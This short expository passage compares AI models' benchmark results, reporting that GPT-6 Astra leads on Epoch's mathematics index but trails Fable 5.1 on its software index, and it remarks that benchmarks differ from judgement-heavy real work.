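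Benchmarks also suggest that a model can lead another in mathematics but trail it in software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The three-point gap in software is small, and software benchmarks consist mostly of clearly stated tasks with tests. The two models' successors differed far more on real work at Epoch, where much of the standard was a matter of judgement.
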